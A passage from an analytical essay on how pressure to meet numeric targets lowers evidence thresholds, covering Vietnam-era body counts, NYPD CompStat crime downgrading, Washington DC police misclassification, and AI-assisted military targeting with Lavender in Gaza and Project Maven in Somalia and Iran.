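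The ratio works best as a reason to investigate a unit. If it became a target, it would lose much of its value, because a commander under pressure to produce rifles could plant them, as the Colombian soldiers did.

### Civilian deaths and the division's defence

In 1972 an Army inspector general's report concluded that there was "a fairly solid case" for between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties in Speedy Express. The American Conservative counts these as deaths. If they were, and if all of them entered the body count, between 46% and 64% of the reported enemy dead were civilians. But "casualties" can include the wounded. The passage the magazine quotes also gives no calculation and states that nobody could determine the precise number.

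Buckley and Shimkin had estimated about 5,000 civilian deaths from interviews with officials and villagers, hospital records and MACV's own documents. The guerrillas' political organisation had claimed 3,000, mostly women, children and old people, for four months of the operation and mainly in two provinces. The Army suggested a higher number than its enemy did, despite having strong reason to prefer a low one, which is good evidence that thousands of civilians died.

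Ewell and Hunt defended their methods in a 1974 book for the Army. They denied being obsessed with body count and said their approach had ended up "unbrutalizing" the war. Hunt said in 2006 that the division had tried to minimize civilian deaths and had not fired artillery near villages. However, Robert Gard, who had commanded the division's artillery, said nobody had told him of any restrictions on firing near villages, and that he had once argued with Ewell over shelling one.

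HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, a review of a later book by Hunt, gives the division more credit. It describes new tactics for flooded country, a programme to reduce losses to booby traps, and the Army's only large sniper programme. The reviewer finds compelling evidence that statistical analysis helped. These changes may explain part of the fall in American losses per reported kill. They do not rebut the charge about civilians, because a division can protect its own soldiers better while those soldiers become less careful about whom they shoot.

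### Were the totals right?

Askonas thinks critics have misunderstood the problem. He believes MACV's totals were off by no more than 15 or 20%, because the largest share of counted deaths came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more controlled and conservative. In his view, the damage occurred in the field, where people were judged by the counts they reported.

Moïse also thinks the totals may have been roughly right, but because two large errors cancelled out, whereas Askonas thinks they were reasonable because much of the counting was careful. Moïse says that Americans could seldom inspect the areas they had shelled and bombed, and that so many communist soldiers died there, or of disease, that the uncounted deaths at least balanced the false ones.

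In early 1967, MACV tried to check its count using 70 captured enemy documents that mentioned units' strength, gains and losses. It derived a death rate of 2.13% a month from these documents and applied it to its estimate of the enemy's total strength. This gave about 58,000 deaths in 1966, only 4.5% more than the official count of 55,524.

Systems Analysis found that the close match was partly a coincidence. MACV had treated every document as covering one month. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 in six months, or under 2% a month, but MACV calculated 11%. Correcting this mistake and using a later, higher estimate of enemy strength gives about 44,000 deaths, a fifth below the official count. MACV had also applied the death rate of combat units to guerrillas and supply troops, who probably fought less.

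The office then made its own estimates from more documents. It estimated that 127,400 enemy were killed from 1965 to 1967, compared with an official count of 179,100. The possible reasons it gave for the gap included double counting and the deaths of civilians whom the Viet Cong had forced to carry supplies.

The same estimate also shows how errors could cancel out. Systems Analysis added 19,400 men who died of wounds or never recovered from them, and 96,500 who died of disease or never recovered from it, for a total of 243,300. MACV ignored disease but added 62,900 for wounds, for a total of 242,000. The totals nearly match largely because of the disease figure, but the evidence for it was so weak that Systems Analysis dropped the category in October 1968. By then the office had read 136 documents and estimated that 138,100 enemy were killed from 1965 to June 1968, about half the official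 count. MACV's allowance for wounds implies that the official count was around 273,000.

These estimates could be too low. Each is a death rate multiplied by the size of the enemy's forces, which MACV repeatedly underestimated. It put North Vietnamese regulars in the South at 55,744 in January 1968 and later admitted there had been 93,501. Systems Analysis used revised figures, but the revisions were incomplete. The analysts warned that their first calculations rested on "a pyramid of unsubstantiated assumptions".

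The dispute over MACV's total matters for judging the strategy of attrition, but much less for judging the threshold for counting a dead person as an enemy. Soldiers who died uncounted in bombed forests may have offset farmers in the Delta who were wrongly counted as guerrillas, but those farmers were still misclassified. A headquarters that looked only at the total could not have detected that one division's standards were falling.

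### Why the doubts changed so little

Senior officials knew about the problem before Speedy Express began. About 350 copies of each Systems Analysis report went to the Pentagon, the CIA, the White House and commanders in Saigon. The estimate that halved the count appeared two months before the operation. But the reports carried a first-page notice that they did not necessarily reflect the Defense Secretary's views, so nobody had to act on them. MACV's own check had seemed to support the count. In November 1967, national security adviser Walt Rostow sent President Johnson a memo titled *MACV Study of the Accuracy of Enemy Body Count*.

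Giving up the body count would also have removed the main evidence that the strategy of attrition was making progress. According to Askonas, MACV collected more than 180 measures but had no strategy by which to judge which ones mattered most. MACV also had little reason to invite scrutiny of the body count, because it was protecting the other figure in the calculation, its estimate of enemy strength. When its intelligence officers wanted to raise that estimate in 1967, Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. MACV later raised some of the figures but dropped whole categories of people from the count, so the total fell.

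The War College study concluded that the Army's climate would not correct itself, because the Army's future leaders were the officers who had done well under the existing rules, while idealistic young officers left. Ewell's career fits this account, since the Army promoted him during Speedy Express and gave him its largest combat command in Vietnam. The study recommended removing statistical competition between units wherever possible, but it listed this under "further study" and put an officer's creed among the measures for prompt adoption.

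The Army's acting general counsel found the sergeant's letter forceful and sincere, and a Vietnam veteran who reviewed it for him thought the pressure it described would be almost irresistible. The Army secretary discussed the allegations with the commander in Vietnam, but neither opened an investigation. In September 1971, Army investigators tentatively identified the sergeant and planned to interview him, but senior officials ended the inquiry that month. *Newsweek* cut Buckley and Shimkin's article from nearly 5,000 words to 1,800 before publishing it in June 1972. Army records indicate that no one in the division faced a court-martial for killing civilians during the operation.

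## CompStat and police numbers

The New York police also judged commanders by counts that their subordinates produced, but the most important count was supposed to fall. Before the department introduced CompStat (short for "compare statistics") in 1994, headquarters received crime figures three to six months late. Under CompStat, according to Silverman and Eterno's *Expert Report* for a lawsuit against the city, staff compiled weekly, monthly and yearly figures for every precinct, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about them in front of their colleagues at twice-weekly meetings. The department ranked commanders partly by these figures and often reassigned those who fell short.

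Silverman and Eterno are CompStat's best-known critics. Silverman is an emeritus professor who wrote a favourable book about the department in 2001, and Eterno is a retired New York police captain who became an academic.

### Two thresholds moving apart

CompStat tracked both crime and police activity. Commanders wanted low counts of serious offences, especially the seven "index" crimes that police report to the FBI, such as robbery, burglary and grand larceny. They also wanted high counts of stops, arrests and court summonses to show that their officers were active. A sergeant could improve both sets of numbers by requiring more evidence to record a robbery and less to stop someone on the street.

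In 2012 Eterno and Silverman asked retired officers how much pressure they had felt. The table gives the share who reported high pressure:

| Pressure to | Retired before 1995 | 1995–2001 | 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people | 9% | 19% | 35% |
| Make arrests | 18% | 35% | 49% |
| Write summonses | 37% | 49% | 62% |
| Obey constitutional rules | 45% | 47% | 36% |

These answers concern pressure and do not show how much evidence officers had when they stopped someone. Firmer evidence on that comes from the lawsuit *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which a federal judge ruled in 2013 that officers had been stopping people without the reasonable suspicion the Constitution requires. That same year, the department ordered officers to write out their reasons for each stop, which later let researchers test how far the threshold could rise again.

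The benefits office could develop the same pair of thresholds. If its director wants many stopped payments and few successful appeals, staff will require little evidence to stop Mrs Novak's payment and a great deal to admit that they were wrong. An AI recommender that proposes only stopping payments would speed up those decisions but not the correction of mistakes.

### A bicycle worth about $1,000

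In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is generally grand larceny, a felony. Theft of cheaper goods is usually a misdemeanour and does not count as an index crime. Suppose a man reports the theft of a bicycle he values at $1,100. The officer can write down that figure, or look on eBay and find that similar bicycles sell for $900. Some commanders did check values on eBay, according to City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that defends CompStat.

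The law uses market value, so checking a victim's valuation is legitimate, but it distorts the figures when officers check only reports on one side of the felony threshold. In a hypothetical precinct with 40 thefts of goods worth about $1,000, victims value 20 above the threshold and 20 below, and are wrong about six in each group. The errors cancel out, so the reported and true numbers of grand larcenies are both 20. A commander who checks only the 20 reported felonies will find six overvalued items and correct them, leaving 14 recorded grand larcenies, a fall of 30%. Because each correction was accurate, an auditor who re-examined the six changed reports would find nothing wrong.

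Other changes are harder to defend. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) quotes a retired officer who recalled colleagues splitting a robbery into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours, because the victim could not identify the robber. Another described officers recording thefts as lost property. This is falsification if the officer knows the item was stolen, but the same entry results if the officer raises the threshold by insisting on proof of theft.

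Downgrading can also hide a pattern of attacks. In a review of Eterno and Silverman's *The Crime Numbers Game*, Allinson (2012) recounts how a detective questioning a rape suspect learned that the man had committed six earlier rapes in apartments. Police had filed them as lesser crimes, mostly criminal trespass.

### The Schoolcraft recordings

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors. At a roll call on October 12, 2009, one of them said that if a robbery victim would not go to see the detectives, "then there is no 61 taken". A 61 is the form that records a crime. On another recording, a supervisor told officers not to take a robbery report if they expected the district attorney to decline the case.

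The roll-call instruction broke department rules, but it did not require anyone to write anything false. Victims who did not go to the detectives because they were frightened or had to get to work were missing from the figures. This extra step made it harder for victims to get help, whereas the second signature in the benefits office protects tenants by making it harder to act against them.

Later that month, police entered Schoolcraft's home and took him to a hospital, where he spent six days in a psychiatric ward. He sued the city, and his lawyer hired Silverman and Eterno as experts. The department's own investigators had confirmed nearly all of his allegations about crime reports. In June 2010 they described "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st precinct", but their report became public only when a journalist obtained it in 2012. This is strong evidence of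 manipulation in one precinct out of 76, but it doesn't show how common the practice was elsewhere.

### What retired officers remembered

Eterno and Silverman used two anonymous surveys to study changes to crime reports under CompStat. In 2008 they wrote to about 1,200 retired officers ranked captain or above, and 491 (about 41%) replied. Of the 309 who had served under CompStat, 157 said they were aware of changes to crime reports. Police often have good reason to correct a report, so the researchers also asked whether the changes were ethical. Of the 160 who answered that question, 54% called the changes highly unethical and 22.5% considered them ethical.

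City Journal objected that respondents might only have heard about the changes, and that many could have been thinking of the same notorious case. It also complained that the researchers had not disclosed a comparable figure for captains who retired before CompStat, and noted that the captains' union had paid for the survey.

The 2012 survey compares retirees from different eras. Eterno and Silverman emailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks and received 1,962 replies, a response rate of 48%. With Verma, they analysed replies from the 1,770 people who had retired since 1981 and gave a usable date. The main question was whether retirees had "personal knowledge" of anyone altering crime reports to improve the figures. The pressure scores in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

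| Retired | Answered the main question | Knew of manipulation | Pressure to downgrade crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 469 | 30.3% | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1994–2001 | 403 | 34.5% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2002–2012 | 860 | 55.5% | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Early accounts, including Allinson's, reported that about half of 871 CompStat-era retirees knew of manipulation. The 871 appear to be those who retired from 2002 onwards, including 11 who skipped the question. People who retired between 1994 and 2001 had also worked under CompStat, and the share who knew of manipulation is 49% for the two groups combined.

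Manipulation evidently began before CompStat. Knowledge of it hardly rose in CompStat's first years, when pressure to report accurately also rose, but it increased greatly later. Silverman and Eterno blame the leaders of that later period, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Commissioner Raymond Kelly. By 2002 crime had already fallen by 60% and the department was losing thousands of officers, yet its leaders would not accept that the decline might level off. A target for cutting crime, like a quota for catching fraud, gets harder to meet honestly the longer an organisation succeeds.

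The design of the survey may account for part of the increase. Eterno and colleagues told everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to describe only the years since 1994. Someone who retired in 1997 was therefore describing about three years, while someone who retired in 2010 was describing about sixteen and had many more chances to come across an altered report. Recent retirees also had fresher memories and may have followed the news about Schoolcraft. Eterno and colleagues concede that "personal knowledge" could have come from a third person.

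They also found that retirees who reported more pressure were more likely to say they knew of manipulation. But a retiree who resented the department might have been more willing to report both. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many officers knew about manipulation. They cannot establish how many crimes it removed from the figures, because a dozen people could answer yes about the same altered report.

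### How far crime fell

The New York police say that index crime has fallen by almost 80% since 1990. Eterno and Silverman agree that crime fell a great deal and dispute only how much.

Manipulation alone could hardly produce a fall of that size. Suppose recorded crime fell from 100 to 20, and police recorded every serious crime at the start but hid one in three by the end. Actual crime would still have fallen by 70%, from 100 to 30. But hiding a few per cent is enough to turn a small annual rise into a fall, and commanders had to answer for such short-term changes.

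Independent measures support a large decline in crime. Allinson reports that the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures for homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with health records, insurance claims and victim surveys, and found strong correlations. Insurers do not benefit when a precinct's figures look good. Eterno and Silverman reply that police have discouraged claims since 1999 by questioning victims of car theft at length and making them return to the scene. They add that police have some influence over the medical examiner, who certifies homicides. The point about car theft is plausible, but influence over one office seems unlikely to hide most of a city's murders.

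Their best counter-evidence comes from hospitals. Between 1999 and 2006, emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 to 47,779, while police recorded nearly 50% fewer assaults. Hospital admissions for assault injuries rose by only 15%, so much of the increase in visits may reflect minor injuries or a change in record keeping. Even so, a 15% rise is difficult to reconcile with the drop in police figures. Whether an assault counts as a felony often depends on an officer's view of how badly someone was hurt, so assaults are easier to downgrade than murders or car thefts.

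Trends in lesser offences also raise suspicion. From 2000 to 2009, felony assaults fell by 42% and misdemeanour assaults by only 9%. Burglaries fell by 41%, while misdemeanour trespass rose by 71%. Downgrading would produce this pattern, but pressure for activity could also have raised the trespass figure, because many trespass cases begin with police going out and making arrests.

If a boss's pressure keeps a figure artificially low, the figure should rise when the boss leaves. In the 50th Precinct, recorded crime fell by 26% in three years under one commander, then rose by 11% in the ten weeks after he left. But City Journal (2014) reported that citywide felonies fell another 4% in the year after Kelly left. Neither example is conclusive, because ten weeks is a short period and nobody has established that manipulation stopped when Kelly left.

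### The 2013 committee

In January 2011 Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime figures. One of them died that year, and the other two finished the review in 2013, about two years late.

According to City Journal, NYPD auditors examined every command twice a year and checked 47,510 crime reports in 2009, up from 29,277 a decade earlier. The share of misclassified reports fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports that the committee called the audit programme "robust" and "professional".

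But the error rate could be low across all reports and still be much higher among thefts near the $1,000 line. The committee also found that "egregious" errors persisted in some precincts even though supervisors had reviewed the reports. In a passage that Eterno and colleagues quote, it said the supervisors might not have been checking properly or, at worst, might have been "complicit in the downgrading".

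*Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property* reports that one officer told the committee he might inflate crime figures at the end of a year so that his superiors would not expect even more of him. A target can therefore distort figures in either direction.

Morganteen (2013) reports that the committee recommended a formal programme of outside review for the audits and more accountability for the officers and supervisors responsible for egregious errors. Kelly promised to adopt the recommendations. The committee had reviewed the auditing system but had not re-examined the crime reports themselves. An auditor who compares a report's classification with its narrative cannot find a robbery that nobody recorded, or detect that a supervisor deleted the words that made an offence a felony.

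### Washington, DC

In a 2011 survey that Eterno and colleagues cite, 79% of the 166 police agencies that replied were using CompStat. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of it in 2002. In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and took temporary control of its police. He alleged that officials had manipulated crime figures to make Washington look safer. The federal inquiries that followed were therefore part of a political fight.

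*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a House Oversight Committee report by Republican staff, draws on interviews with seven serving district commanders and one who was suspended. It describes crime briefings held twice a week in person and three times by video. Commanders said that the police chief, Pamela Smith, berated people whose figures had risen and had some of them transferred. The department publishes a daily count of nine serious offences. When one commander described a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is included in the count, a senior officer sent back word that it was endangerment with a firearm, which is not. Another commander noticed burglaries recorded as unlawful entry and theft.

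The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) draws on the same interviews and reaches the opposite conclusion. All eight commanders said that crime had fallen since 2023. One reported feeling no pressure to downgrade offences. Another, whom the Republicans quote on the disguised burglaries, told the committee that hiding crime would leave the district with fewer officers and other resources. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check either side's choice of quotations.

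Federal prosecutors reviewed almost 6,000 police reports. U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee, announced that a "significant number" were misclassified in ways that made crime look lower, but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. The Democrats cite a leaked draft of the prosecutors' findings that gives less support to the claim about shootings. In the draft, prosecutors identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon.

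The department's own investigation is more persuasive because the police had little to gain from finding their own officials at fault, although new leaders may have wanted to blame the old ones. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes the 554-page investigation. Investigators accused several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They proposed firing 13 people. They did not find that Smith, who resigned in December 2025 and denies manipulating figures, had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Newsday reported that by July 2026, two of the 13 had left the department and 11 were still on leave.

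Crime in Washington has probably fallen all the same. Homicides, which are hard to conceal, have dropped every year since 2023.

In July 2026 the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, which explains how misclassification could have gone unnoticed but does not test whether past figures were accurate. It describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls. Around 2013 the department closed the independent unit that checked classifications, and never replaced it. The department's software let authorised users change the classification of an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it, and nobody routinely read the logs of these changes. Staff also told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the trends they wanted.

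Honest mistakes could also go unnoticed. In August 2025 a supervisor told a dispatcher to file three calls under one case number, believing they concerned the same event. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the department recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher asked for clarification.

The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and is setting up a new office to review reports. But it refused one part, comparing crime reports with emergency calls, because operators do not classify calls under the criminal code and officers often learn more at the scene. The inspector general replied that a mismatch is not necessarily an error and asked the department to reconsider. British inspectors of crime recording already make this comparison. Emergency operators are not judged on a district's crime figures, and their logs could reveal a robbery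 for which officers never filled in a form, as happened in Schoolcraft's precinct.

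## AI-assisted military targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armies rarely let outsiders see why they chose a target, so most public knowledge of AI-assisted targeting comes from anonymous officers and officials, and from groups that count the dead. Some Israeli officers have given unusually direct testimony about a threshold that fell under pressure to produce more targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reports what six intelligence officers said about an AI recommender that the Israeli army used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the investigation with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

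### How Lavender turned scores into a list

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Its developers trained it on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to identify features they shared. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 gives examples of such features, such as changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Lavender searched for the shared features in everyone else and rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

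Lavender's ratings produced targets only once someone chose a cutoff. +972 Magazine reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. That number depended on the cutoff and on how the army defined a militant. One of the magazine's sources complained that the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to rate similar people highly.

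About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged about 90% of them to be connected to Hamas, and the army then approved the system for wide use. The reported 10% error rate is therefore the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. Abraham's sources said these included police officers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

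The 90% precision figure came from a sample taken at the cutoff in force that day. Suppose, for illustration, that the list then held 25,000 people, and that a lower cutoff later added 12,000 more, of whom 60% were militants. The number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,500 to 7,300 and precision would fall to about 80%, but officers could still quote the 90% they had been told.

Human review did little to catch these errors. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, officers admitted to spending only 20 seconds before signing off on a strike, and many checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Officers could use this check to catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name. One source, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024),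 said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a rating.

Working eight-hour shifts, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than twelve years without a day off at an hour each. The army could have assigned more officers, but a list that long was useful for bombing only if somebody was willing to approve names quickly.

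### Days without enough targets

Officers told Abraham that the army had quickly run out of targets and that their superiors constantly demanded more. On days when too few people had a rating high enough to authorise a strike, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

This closely matches what the reward model predicts for people who are behind on a quota. Demand stayed high, the strong cases ran out, and the officers accepted weaker ones. The testimony does not establish whether they raised the threshold again when stronger targets became available, or whether the lower threshold became normal, as in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*.

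A ranked list makes it easy to lower the cutoff. An intelligence officer who needs another target would otherwise have to find evidence against somebody new. Lavender had already ranked the next names, so lowering the cutoff made them available as targets without anyone learning more about them. This removed much of the work that would have slowed the officers down, though Lavender did not create the pressure for more targets.

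The officers also seem to have thought many of these targets unimportant. +972 Magazine reports that the army used unguided bombs because it did not want to spend expensive ones on what one officer called "garbage targets". A target of little military value should require stronger evidence, because a correct strike gains less. If the harm of a wrong strike is 9 and the benefit of a correct one falls from 1 to 0.25, the threshold should rise from 90% to 97%, but the officers described it falling.

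### Limits on civilian deaths

The army also changed its limit on how many civilians a strike could kill, which was separate from how sure officers had to be that the target was a militant. +972 Magazine's sources said that military officials raised this limit and relaxed the criteria for killing people in their homes. In some cases, officials authorised the killing of hundreds of civilians to reach one senior commander. For a junior militant, Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks.

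Commanders made these decisions; they did not result from reviewers gradually lowering their standards. The decisions would have led to more civilian deaths even if Lavender had never made a mistake. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the army could bomb them at home, where their families and neighbours were.

Whether the standard of evidence for strikes in Gaza fell cannot be judged from the death toll alone, because the limit on civilian deaths has a much larger effect on the toll. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, ten of them on the wrong man, with a limit of 15 bystander deaths per strike. The rules then allow up to 1,500 bystander deaths, in addition to the ten misidentified men. A perfect recommender would eliminate the ten wrong strikes, but the remaining 90 could still kill up to 1,350 bystanders. These bystander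 figures are upper limits, not estimates of what happened.

### The army's denial

The Israeli military denied using AI to decide who was a militant. It said its systems are tools that assist officers, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is legitimate under its directives and international law.

The army's account is partly compatible with the officers' testimony, since an army can require an independent examination on paper while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. Police in St. Louis similarly ignored a written policy on facial recognition. But the two accounts conflict on what the rules were, because the officers said the army had given them blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

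Neither side has published the records that would settle the matter, such as a dated log of the cutoff and of the time officers spent on each target. Six anonymous sources cannot represent an entire intelligence service, and officers who objected to the bombing were probably more willing to talk to a magazine critical of it. But the sources were describing their own part in possible war crimes, which they had little reason to invent. The wide coverage that followed adds less support than it may seem to, because +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so both outlets relied on the same people.

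The testimony is good evidence that some officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. It is unknown how often they did this, how far they lowered it, or how many people died as a result.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

The United States began using AI to look for targets several years before the war in Gaza. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which developed software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google was its first major technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what happened in Somalia, where American forces fighting the armed group Al Shabaab began using Maven in December 2017.

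The analysis uses records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
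| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

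Several things changed besides Maven, and any of them could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

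The timing of the increase could help separate some of these causes. For about nine months of the "before" period, the looser rules reportedly applied but Maven had not yet arrived. If strikes and civilian deaths had already risen by the summer of 2017, the new rules would be the more likely explanation. A jump only after December would strengthen the case against Maven, though it would not be conclusive. The two-year totals don't show when the increase began, because they combine those nine months with the earlier, stricter period.

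In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a version of the analysis for The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but the same figures don't establish that Maven increased harm. It is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, according to the analysis, as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

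The project's staff seem to have regarded Somalia as a place where mistakes had fewer consequences for them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson's book on the project also reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on footage from there. But an organisation that feels few consequences from its errors will tolerate a low decision threshold even without a quota.

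### A vehicle near Barisha

Maven also found things that people had missed, which affected who came under attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had overlooked, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

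A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone who had to decide quickly during a raid wrongly judged the people in it to be a threat. A better detector gives commanders more of these judgements to make. The additional cases may be harder, since people were already noticing the obvious ones.

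### A thousand targets in a day

By 2026 Maven had grown from a video-analysis project into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning strikes. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying the system was also used to find the unit best placed to strike each target and to propose how to attack. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents inside the system.

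The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the American military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each one.

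GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the number of reviewers stayed the same and they tried to keep up, each target would get a fifth as much review time. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding.

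The system's speed matters more because it appears to be less accurate than the people it helps. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The version used in Iran may have been more accurate. The figures also cover only object recognition in images, whereas the war's most notorious error involved a building that had been on American lists for years.

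Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not would be difficult even with full access to the records. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any strikes without it to compare.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

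The school building had once been part of the base. Yuan (2026), of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a July 2026 CNN report on how it stayed on the target list. A 2013 satellite image showed the base and the school in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them, and the school had its own entrance. A December 2025 image showed people playing in the yard.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government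 Accountability Office warned in 2020 of long-standing problems.

In the final weeks before the war, according to CNN's three sources, senior Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update every entry, so they began with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which were mobile and posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many "low-tier" entries, including the school's, stayed out of date, some by a decade.

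Both databases carried warnings that information about targets in Iran needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were embedded in the platform staff used to develop targets. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. In the CNN report that followed, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency".

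Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then produced coordinates from the old data, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's March report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked or discussed the target with Israel's military beforehand.

Updating the launcher entries first was sensible because launchers can move within hours. The naval base could not move, so striking it could have waited. With too few analysts to check every entry, the commanders could have struck fewer targets, but according to CNN they kept up the volume. They may have had reasons to hit fixed sites on the first day, such as surprise, but no one has publicly explained why the strike on this building could not wait for a current photograph.

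The warnings were a procedural threshold, and bypassing them was a decision rather than gradual drift. The neglect of the database is a better example of drift, since missed updates accumulated for years without visible harm. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An alert prompting new verification makes it harder to argue that new verification was not feasible.

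Another review might still have missed the school, as earlier ones had. But a review in 2026 would have had a better chance of finding it, because the latest image showed people in the yard and, as Reuters found, the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Military doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting. One former official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it.

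### The dispute over AI's role

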